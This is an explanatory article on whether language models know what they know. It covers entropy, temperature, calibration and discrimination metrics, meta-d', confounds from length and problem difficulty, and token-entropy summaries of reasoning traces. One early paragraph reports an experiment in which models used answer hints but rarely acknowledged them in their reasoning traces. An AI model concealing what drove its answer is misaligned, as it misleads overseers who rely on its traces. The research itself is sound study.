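# Metacognition in language models: whether models know what they know, and entropy as a signal of correct reasoning

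## Uncertainty, self-knowledge and problems whose answers can be checked

Metacognition means assessing one's own thinking and using that assessment to decide what to do next. A student who doubts an answer and rechecks the working does both. Researchers who study metacognition in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask whether anything in a model or its output distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones, and whether the model can use that difference. Models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so tone does little to help a reader tell them apart. A reliable sign of error would let a system abstain, try again or pass the question to a person.

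Much of the research looks for that sign in the probabilities from which a model builds its text.

### How a language model produces an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. The network first computes a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. The textbook gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which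 softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. It could pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), but the result is the same on every run and, as Jurafsky and Martin note, tends to be generic and repetitive. The usual method is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability: "the" would come next in about a third of runs. A setting called temperature adjusts how adventurous the draw is. It divides every score u by a number T before the softmax:

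p(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T)

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it.

Current models usually write a good deal before they answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, comes out of the same loop, and each of its tokens joins the text from which the model predicts the next one. Given 17 × 24, a model might start from 17 × 20 = 340 on one run and from 24 × 10 = 240 on another, and arrive at 408 both times. The probability of an answer a to a question q is therefore a sum over every trace r that the model could have written:

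P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

There are too many possible traces to list, so researchers estimate the sum by running the model many times and counting how often each answer appears. A model can spread its probability across many different first steps and still be almost certain to finish at 408.

A trace is also an unreliable record of how the model got to its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues put hints to the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces.

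### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p(1), p(2) and so on, it is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

in units called bits. A fair coin gives −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads gives zero. With n equally likely outcomes the entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ n. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which turns 1 bit into 0.69 "nats" and changes nothing else.)

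Applied to the four-word example, the formula shows what temperature does:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | just under 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | about 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | almost 2 |

The network's scores are identical in all four rows. An entropy figure therefore depends partly on the temperature the operator chose, and figures from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same temperature to compute the distribution.

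Entropy measures how widely a model's probabilities are spread over possible next tokens, and they can be spread widely for reasons unrelated to truth. "So long and thanks for" has several acceptable continuations, none of them an error. A model that puts 0.95 probability on the wrong digit of a sum has low entropy and is still wrong. Researchers have to test by experiment whether low entropy goes with correct answers, and to do that they need to know which answers are correct.

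### Problems with a checkable answer

A task is verifiable when a mechanical procedure can check whether the final answer is right. The procedure may compare a number with a known result, match a letter against a multiple-choice answer key, or run a program against a set of tests.

Checkable answers matter for self-knowledge because a confidence level has to refer to a definite event. If a model is 80% confident in its answer to 17 × 24, the event is that the answer is correct, but there is no agreed event for 80% confidence in an essay on the causes of the First World War. A researcher can also ask a model the same checkable question a hundred times and mark every answer automatically. This gives a success rate to compare with the model's confidence, which is a much finer measure than a single right or wrong answer. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026)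 point out that the measures psychologists derive from signal detection theory (the mathematics of telling a signal from noise) typically require constrained response formats or an outside judgement of correctness. These measures apply less directly to open-ended writing.

Checking only the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. A trace with two errors that cancel out will pass, and so will a lucky guess, which happens a quarter of the time when a model guesses blindly among four options. A model may also fail because it lacks a fact, or because it makes an arithmetic mistake despite having everything it needs. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) avoids mixing these two kinds of failure by testing models only on multiple-choice questions of fact, which require knowledge but no working out. Mathematics and programming problems don't allow this separation,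 so a warning sign there may reflect a problem with the method, the execution or both. People most want a trustworthy confidence signal for questions that have no answer key, but a signal's success on checkable problems is at best suggestive evidence that it will work on those questions.

### Monitoring and control

Most of this research borrows its framework from work on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognition into two levels. The object level carries out tasks such as memorising a word or searching for a name, and the meta-level holds a model of that activity. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or stop an action.

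Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. It can be hard to tell which of the two has failed. In one of their experiments, people studied a list at their own pace and were told to stay with each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. They later recalled 49%. The recall score doesn't show whether they felt sure and were mistaken, which would be a failure of monitoring, or stopped while still in doubt, which would be a failure of control.

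Two further points from Nelson and Narens apply well to machines. They treated introspection as an imperfect instrument whose valid output and distortion can both be measured. They also found that people's judgements of how easy an item will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall do not correlate highly with one another. Even in humans, then, "knowing what one knows" looks like several abilities. Some of them rely on fallible cues. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry, ease of processing often accompanies correct recall, but in hurried reasoning the fluency of people's own responses creates an illusion of correctness.

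Researchers on language models use the word much more loosely. Liu and colleagues found no clear definition in the literature, and report that "metacognition" often means simply that a model reviews and revises its output. The definitions they collected hardly describe the same thing. Li and colleagues mean an ability to evaluate competence from internal representations. For Lu and colleagues, "metacognitive confidence" is how strongly a model believes it knows something, whether or not it is true. Fleig-Goldstein requires control, meaning that a model must maintain its performance by changing strategy when the constraints of a task change, and must show observable signs of having done so. The survey includes all of these uses. It concludes that models are "not yet capable of robust metacognition", though it also lists evidence that they have weak or limited forms of it and can improve with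 training.

*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, counting monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control. By that standard, an entropy value that a researcher computes but the model never uses is only a diagnostic. In the loosest usage, a model that follows an instruction to double-check its work already qualifies as metacognitive. Since we learn so little from calling a finding metacognitive, it is sensible to ask, as van Duijn and colleagues do, what exactly the model monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result affects what the model does next.

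### Four things "the model knows what it knows" can mean

The phrase "models know what they know" covers at least four claims. The first is that a model's outputs carry information about whether its answers are correct. The second is that the model can report this information. The third is that the information is about this model in particular, rather than about how hard the question is for anyone. The fourth is that the model acts on the information.

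Carrying information about correctness demands the least of a model. Its outputs do this whenever the chance of a right answer differs between, say, low-entropy and high-entropy outputs. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives an example for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. A randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This measures discrimination, the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is a separate property, the match between confidence and actual success rates, and on this measure the same model was overconfident. Neither property implies self-awareness, just as a sleeping patient's temperature can indicate a fever without the patient being aware of it.

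To report the information, the model must also put it into words when someone asks. Steyvers and Peters find that confidence computed from token probabilities tends to separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence models state. The stated confidence therefore leaves out some of the information in the probabilities, and a poor verbal report does not show that the model lacks that information.

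A model's report can also be accurate without reflecting anything specific to that model. Questions that defeat one model tend to defeat others, so "this looks difficult" will often be right whichever model says it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give the example of someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer and correctly announces a fever, which anyone else in the room could have done. They reserve "introspection" for a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. To test for it, they had four models write sentences and judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, and they judged their own output no better than other models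 judged it. Temperature acts on the scores after the network has computed them, so this failure is weak evidence about whether models know when they are correct, but the comparison with outsiders is still useful. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to concepts that researchers inject into a model's activations. A detection counts only if it comes before the model has mentioned the concept, because after that any reader of the text could notice it.

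Acting on this information is a separate ability. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, asked 20 models to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by 39 percentage points, the widest gap of any model. In another task, the models chose beforehand whether to answer directly, take a hint for half credit or decline for quarter credit, and Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as monitoring without regulation. The payoffs weaken that interpretation, because a hint for half credit is worth taking only when the model's unaided chance of success is below one half, and Sonnet was right on most items. To test control, researchers need to establish what a well-informed agent would have done.

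Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Token probabilities can predict a model's errors even if it states 90% confidence about everything. A model can also accurately report its chances of being right using only features of the question that an outsider could use too. A later claim can also hold without an earlier one, since a model can usefully abstain from generally difficult kinds of questions without using information specific to itself. Which claims need to hold depends on the purpose. If a separate program uses entropy to decide when to retry, the outputs only need to contain information about correctness, because the program controls the retries. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) takes this approach, pairing a model's self-assessments with a learned control rule, on the principle that monitoring becomes useful only when something connects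 it to control.

Researchers draw the signals themselves from four families:

- Token entropy: the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position in a trace, or a summary of it over many positions.
- Agreement between answers: how concentrated the final answers are when the model attempts the same question several times. Majority voting, which adopts the most common answer, uses the same samples.
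- Stated confidence: a probability or a yes/no judgement about its own success that the model gives on request.
- Trained or probed estimates: predictions of success that a model learns to make through further training, or that a probe, a small separate predictor, reads from its internal activations.

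## How a confidence signal is scored

Each of these signals assigns a number to an answer. On verifiable tasks, researchers score a signal by comparing these numbers with whether the answers are correct. They score calibration (whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) separately from discrimination (whether right answers rank above wrong ones), because a signal can have either without the other.

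### Two models and ten problems

Suppose two models each attempt ten problems and solve five. Model A reports a confidence of 0.5 every time. Model B reports 0.99 when it is right and 0.92 when it is wrong.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. As Steyvers and Peters describe it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. ECE averages these gaps, weighting each bin b by the n(b) answers it holds out of N:

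ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − average confidence(b)|

With ten equal bins, Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers all fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Their average confidence is 0.955 and their accuracy is 0.5, so Model B's ECE is 0.455.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence c than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half:

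AUROC = P(c(right) > c(wrong)) + ½ P(c(right) = c(wrong))

When a model solves five of ten problems, its answers form 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model B's confidence is higher for the right answer in all 25 pairs, so its AUROC is 1.0. Model A's confidence is the same for both answers in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is what random confidence scores would get on average.

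The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the confidence and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c(i) − y(i))²

Model A scores 0.25. Model B scores about 0.423, because its squared error is almost zero on right answers but 0.92², about 0.846, on each wrong one. The Brier score combines the two properties. It equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus a term that depends only on the success rate and is 0.25 for both models. Model B gets the largest possible credit, 0.25, but still scores worse than Model A because its calibration penalty is 0.423.

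| | Best value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.455 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.423 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model B is much more useful than Model A for deciding when to abstain, although two of the three scores favour Model A. A system that withholds every answer with confidence below 0.95 keeps Model B's five right answers and drops its five wrong ones. Model B's confidence values are also easy to correct. Someone with a set of marked answers can see that the answers at 0.99 are right and those at 0.92 are wrong, and relabel the two values 1 and 0. Without this correction, a user who reads 0.92 as a 92% chance of being right will trust five wrong answers. Neither a threshold nor relabelling can separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because it gives them all the same confidence.

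Such repairs don't always carry over to another model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted a combined confidence score on one family of models and applied it to another. The ranking mostly held up, with an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.864 in five of six transfers. Calibration transferred less well. A score fitted on Google's Gemma-3 models had an ECE of 0.343 on the Olmo-3 models, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3.

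Many confidence signals are not probabilities. An entropy of 1.75 bits, for example, can't be calibrated until it is converted into a probability of being right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because ECE and the Brier score need a meaningful probability scale, while AUROC needs only a ranking. *ChainUQ* (2026) adds a precision-recall measure for cases where the numbers of right and wrong answers are very unequal.

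### Accuracy on the answers that remain

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate would change if a system declined to answer when its confidence was low. Researchers rank the answers by confidence, drop the least confident ones step by step, and plot the error rate among the rest (the risk) against the fraction still answered (the coverage). Many plot accuracy instead of risk. Model B's accuracy is 50% at full coverage, 62.5% at 80% coverage and 100% at 50% coverage. Model A's curve stays flat at 50% on average, because its tied confidence scores force the system to drop answers at random.

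In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the confidence signal for four small open-weight models on factual questions. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Base from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma-2 gained less, from 62.7% to 80.1%, but was still more accurate. The gain reflects the quality of the signal. The final accuracy, which probably matters more to someone choosing a system to deploy, also depends on how accurate the model was before filtering.

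AUROC can mislead when a system uses one fixed confidence threshold, as real systems often do. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.865 for both Mercury Decide and Clef. Yet among answers given a probability of 0.90 or more, Mercury Decide was wrong 7.39% of the time and Clef 3.37%. A third model, Kev 4B, had a lower AUROC (0.784) and was wrong on only 3.02% of such answers, but it was that confident on just 199 of 1,273 questions.

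### Separating self-knowledge from skill

AUROC has a further weakness as a measure of self-knowledge, which is that it tends to rise with skill at the task. Signal detection theory explains why. Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory supposes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, drawn from one bell curve for negative sentences and from another for positive ones. The observer answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

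d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences labelled positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences labelled positive. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

On this account, confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the cut-off. If the curves are far apart, right answers mostly lie well away from the cut-off and errors lie close to it, so confidence easily separates right answers from errors. If the curves overlap heavily, confidence will separate them poorly even if the observer uses the evidence perfectly. Two models can therefore differ in AUROC simply because one is better at the task.

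Meta-d′ corrects for this by working backwards. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that researchers actually observed. Dividing it by the real d′ gives a ratio. At 1, the ratings use all the evidence that went into the answers, and at 0 they are uninformative. The ratio can exceed 1 if more information arrives between the answer and the rating. (Some researchers use the difference, meta-d′ − d′, instead, as Liu and colleagues note.)

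*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the measure to three models from 2025. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. The first task had 20,000 trials, and the other two had 10,000 each.

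| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
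| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine ratios are reliably below 1. DeepSeek's AUROC drops from 0.80 on the sentiment task to 0.57 on the missing-word task, but its ratio hardly changes, so the drop reflects lower skill at the task rather than worse self-knowledge. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. Mistral on the speech-or-writing task has a higher ratio than DeepSeek on the sentiment task but a lower AUROC.

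In its standard form, the ratio depends on strong assumptions: there are exactly two possible answers, the evidence lies on one dimension, and the bell curves have equal spread. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge recent findings that the ratio is not fully independent of skill or of a general tendency towards high confidence.

The need for two answers matters most here, because a mathematics problem has no such structure. Researchers can force a fit by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but Cacioli shows that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of results, so their ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of Cacioli's own paper had used the ratio in this way. The revised version uses an information-theoretic measure based on work by Peter Dayan:

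I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

The score is the fraction of the entropy of whether an answer is right that disappears once the confidence is known. Model B scores 1 and Model A scores 0. The measure doesn't assume bell curves and works for any kind of question. On one set of trivia questions, the four models ranged from 0.151 (Gemma-2) to 0.300 (Llama-3-8B-Base), so confidence removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty about correctness. However, the measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC did, on this set and on a second one. Dividing by the total entropy adjusts for how often a model is right but doesn't estimate how much evidence the model had, so the measure can't replace the meta-d′ ratio for separating self-knowledge from skill.

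### Ranking questions and ranking attempts

An AUROC computed over a whole benchmark compares right and wrong answers that mostly belong to different questions. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its stated confidence is always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones. Its calibration is perfect, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions its AUROC is 0.95. But if the model answers one question ten times, all ten answers have the same confidence, so confidence can't help identify which are right.

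Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the point as an equation:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(same question) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. If a benchmark has one attempt per question, λ is zero, so the pooled score alone cannot show that a signal detects anything about the individual attempt.

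Differences in problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut took 192,315 published solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by how often the other solutions to the same problem were right, without reading the solution or the problem. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers report for probes of a model's internal activations. Bulut then rebuilt one such probe, which reads the activations after only four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems, but 0.496, about chance, within single problems, measured on the 22 that had enough failures to test.

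The pattern extends to signals computed from next-token distributions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The right answer had the lower average token entropy in 70.9% of pairs from different questions and in 50.9% of pairs from the same question. Some of that gap comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which contribute only to the comparison between questions. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with mixed results and compared question averages, entropy scored 0.608 between questions and 0.532 within them.

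Comparing attempts at the same question is the stricter test of whether a signal responds to errors in a particular piece of reasoning. A signal of question difficulty can work well for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but not for choosing among several attempts at one question. Ordinary calibration scores are a poor guide to how well a signal does the latter. Of four confidence methods that Taubenfeld and colleagues compared, a yes/no self-rating had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) after rescaling, at 0.005, but favoured the right attempt in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. The probability that the model assigned to "yes" had an ECE of 0.030 and favoured the right attempt in 62.3%.

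### Other sources of misleading scores

High accuracy can make uninformative confidence look calibrated. A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.45 on a benchmark where it scores 50%, and 0.03 on one where it scores 92%, though on both its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A fall in measured overconfidence from one generation of models to the next may therefore mean only that the newer models make fewer mistakes. Accuracy is also a poor proxy for discrimination. In Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test, ranking the models by accuracy gave roughly the reverse of ranking them by how selectively they withdrew errors. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for selectivity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth and second.

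ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.62 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.68 and are right 40% of the time. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0. With twenty equal bins, the two halves fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.28.

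Multiple-choice questions put a ceiling on AUROC because no signal taken from the model can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If a fraction g of the right answers are lucky guesses, the best achievable AUROC is 1 − g/2, assuming the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's right answers on a hard science test were lucky, which sets the ceiling at 0.735. Using agreement between the model's answers as the signal gave an AUROC of 0.605, which is less poor relative to that ceiling than to 1.

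Length is a more common problem. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. Althoubi found that output length alone reached an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics. Counting words that seem to express doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", in Qwen3-8B's traces gave 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. Length is a legitimate predictor and takes almost no computation. A new signal should at least beat it, or still work among traces of similar length, before anyone claims it measures something else.

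Answer length can also cause marking errors. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that random marking errors only add noise to AUROC, whereas errors that correlate with the signal bias it. In their tests, plain answer length competed well with purpose-built signals when the marking relied on word overlap, but came last when a language model did the marking. Exact matching largely avoids this problem when the answer is a number or an option letter, but not when it is free text. The automatic marker in Cacioli's study had rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted from one model, and 26% from another, largely because it missed right answers inside longer sentences. With corrected marks, Mistral's model fell from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was, and Cacioli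 withdrew the paper's earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence.

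## Entropy of single tokens in a reasoning trace

Token entropy costs almost nothing to obtain, because a model computes a next-token distribution for every token it writes anyway. If p(v) is the probability of token v at position t, given all the text before it, the token entropy is

H(t) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary and the result in nats.

### Doubt about wording and doubt about the answer

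Suppose a model is about to begin a sentence and gives "So" and "Thus" a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats. Nothing is at stake, since the same calculation can follow either word. A few tokens later the model has to write a digit. It gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01:

H = −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 nats

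Entropy is twelve times lower at the position where the solution goes wrong. A program that looked for the most uncertain token would flag the harmless "So" and miss the error.

The entropy formula treats tokens as unrelated labels, so it counts two ways of saying the same thing as two outcomes. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the candidates are "company" and "company's". The entropy there is high, but little depends on the choice.

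### Other measures from the same distribution

The simplest alternative is the log-probability of the token that the model wrote. Researchers usually average it over a response, or negate the average and take its exponential, which gives the perplexity. For a single token, the value depends on which token happens to be sampled. In the digit example, it is −0.01 when the model samples the more likely digit and −4.61 when it samples the other, which happens one time in a hundred. Entropy is the average of the negated values, weighted by how often each occurs (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.056), so the two measures tend to move together. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, the median probability of the chosen token falls steadily as entropy rises.

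Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed measuring how far the distribution is from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ ln(V × p(v))

This is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a close relative that needs only the k most probable tokens:

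token confidence = −(1/k) Σ ln p(v)

The average negative log-probability of the top k tokens rises with certainty, although it looks like a measure of surprise. With k = 2, an even split gives 0.693, while a 99/1 split gives −½(ln 0.99 + ln 0.01), or about 2.31. This happens because the average weights all k tokens equally. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers. Entropy multiplies each logarithm by the token's own probability, so unlikely tokens add almost nothing.

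| Measure (two-token vocabulary) | "So" or "Thus", 50/50 | Wrong digit, 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Log-probability of the likelier token | −0.693 | −0.010 |
| Self-certainty | 0 | 1.61 |
| Token confidence, k = 2 | 0.693 | 2.31 |

The last two measures keep rising when entropy is already close to zero. If the probability of the favoured digit rises from 99% to 99.99%, entropy drops from 0.056 to 0.001, but token confidence doubles to 4.61. The wrong digit is still the more certain token on all four measures, so switching between them doesn't solve the problem.

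The choice of measure can matter, however, when picking among whole responses. Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses per question from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used each measure to select one. On recent mathematics questions, only self-certainty kept improving in accuracy up to 64 samples; the other measures levelled off or declined after 16. The others also favoured longer responses, and perplexity tended to favour responses that never reached an answer, some of which repeated themselves, since repeated text is easy to predict. Even so, self-certainty alone did worse than a plain majority vote, scoring 56.7% against 63.4% with 64 samples on the MATH benchmark of competition problems.

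These measures also require a model's full next-token probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose. Some expose none. When the top 20 log-probabilities are available, researchers can convert them to probabilities, rescale these to sum to one, and compute an approximate entropy, as *Don't Blink* (2026) does for models that reason about images. This approximation ignores the rest of the vocabulary and cannot exceed ln 20, or about 3.00 nats.

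### Summarising a whole trace

A trace can run to thousands of tokens, so comparing traces requires summarizing each one's token entropies as a single number. The most common summary is the mean, which barely changes when entropy rises at only a few tokens. If a 3,000-token trace averages 0.2 nats, one mistaken token at 2 nats raises the mean by only 0.0006 nats. Using the maximum avoids this problem, but the score then depends on a single token, whose entropy may be high only because the model could have worded something several ways. A longer trace also has more chances to contain a high-entropy token.

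Fu and colleagues tried summaries between these extremes. They average token confidence over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, then score the trace by its least confident window or by the mean of the least confident 10% of windows. They also use tail confidence, which averages only the final stretch, because long traces often deteriorate towards the end. Their method, DeepConf, uses such scores to weight votes and stop low-confidence traces early. On 30 competition problems with 4,096 traces each, the bottom-10% and tail scores separated correct from incorrect traces more clearly than the overall mean did. Some of that separation may reflect differences in difficulty between the problems.

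Another problem with the weakest-window score is that it falls as a trace gets longer. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 traces for each of 500 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared only traces for the same problem. The score's AUROC was 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on grade-school word problems, while preferring the shorter trace achieved 0.715 and 0.636. With the effect of length removed, the weakest-window score's AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, about chance.

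Mallappa attributes this to confidence drifting slowly up and down along a trace, which gives longer traces more time to drift low. Within single long traces on the competition problems, extending the measured portion from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the weakest-window score by 0.74. Shuffling the same tokens, which removes the drift, reduced that drop to 0.15. The model was small, and many of its traces were shorter than one window, so their score was just the mean. Fu and colleagues worked with much larger models and harder problems, where the relation between length and correctness may differ.

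The end of a trace does seem to be informative about correctness. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small network to predict correctness from the sequence of confidence values, without the text. Across three benchmarks, 64-token windows near the end of the trace generally predicted correctness better than earlier ones. The network also predicted correctness better than a fixed average of the confidence values at the end, so averaging evidently discards some useful information.

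A tail score can miss an early mistake that the model goes on to treat as correct. If the model misreads the question and then calculates without error, the trace may end with as much confidence as a correct one. Kang and colleagues give a worked example in which an early algebra error lowers self-certainty in the later steps too, but one example can't establish how often that happens.

For some purposes the choice of summary hardly matters. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates a trace by the average probability of its least probable tokens, and uses the ratings to select which traces count when comparing models. Using the average log-probability of the full trace instead left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.983. However, errors in scoring individual traces can cancel out in such a ranking, but not when choosing a single answer.

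### Right and wrong answers from one model

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much token entropy differs between right and wrong answers. They had the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark 20 times. After dropping 49 empty responses, they computed three summary statistics from the full next-token distributions. AUROC here measures how well higher values of a statistic distinguish incorrect responses from correct ones.

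| Summary of the response | Correct (nats) | Incorrect (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |
| Largest rise between neighbouring tokens | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Peak token entropy | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |

Mean entropy is about twice as high in incorrect responses as in correct ones. Peak entropy is the weakest of the three signals, partly because correct responses also have high peaks. Their average peak is 3.147 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 23 tokens. Both average peaks exceed 3.00 nats, the maximum entropy for 20 tokens, so a user who can see only the top 20 tokens would find a smaller difference between the peaks, or none.

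These AUROC figures compare responses to different problems, so they partly reflect how difficult the problems are. Ding and colleagues therefore also compared correct and incorrect responses to the same problem, using the 463 problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Incorrect responses had higher mean entropy on 88% of these problems. The average increase was 112% and the median was 84%.

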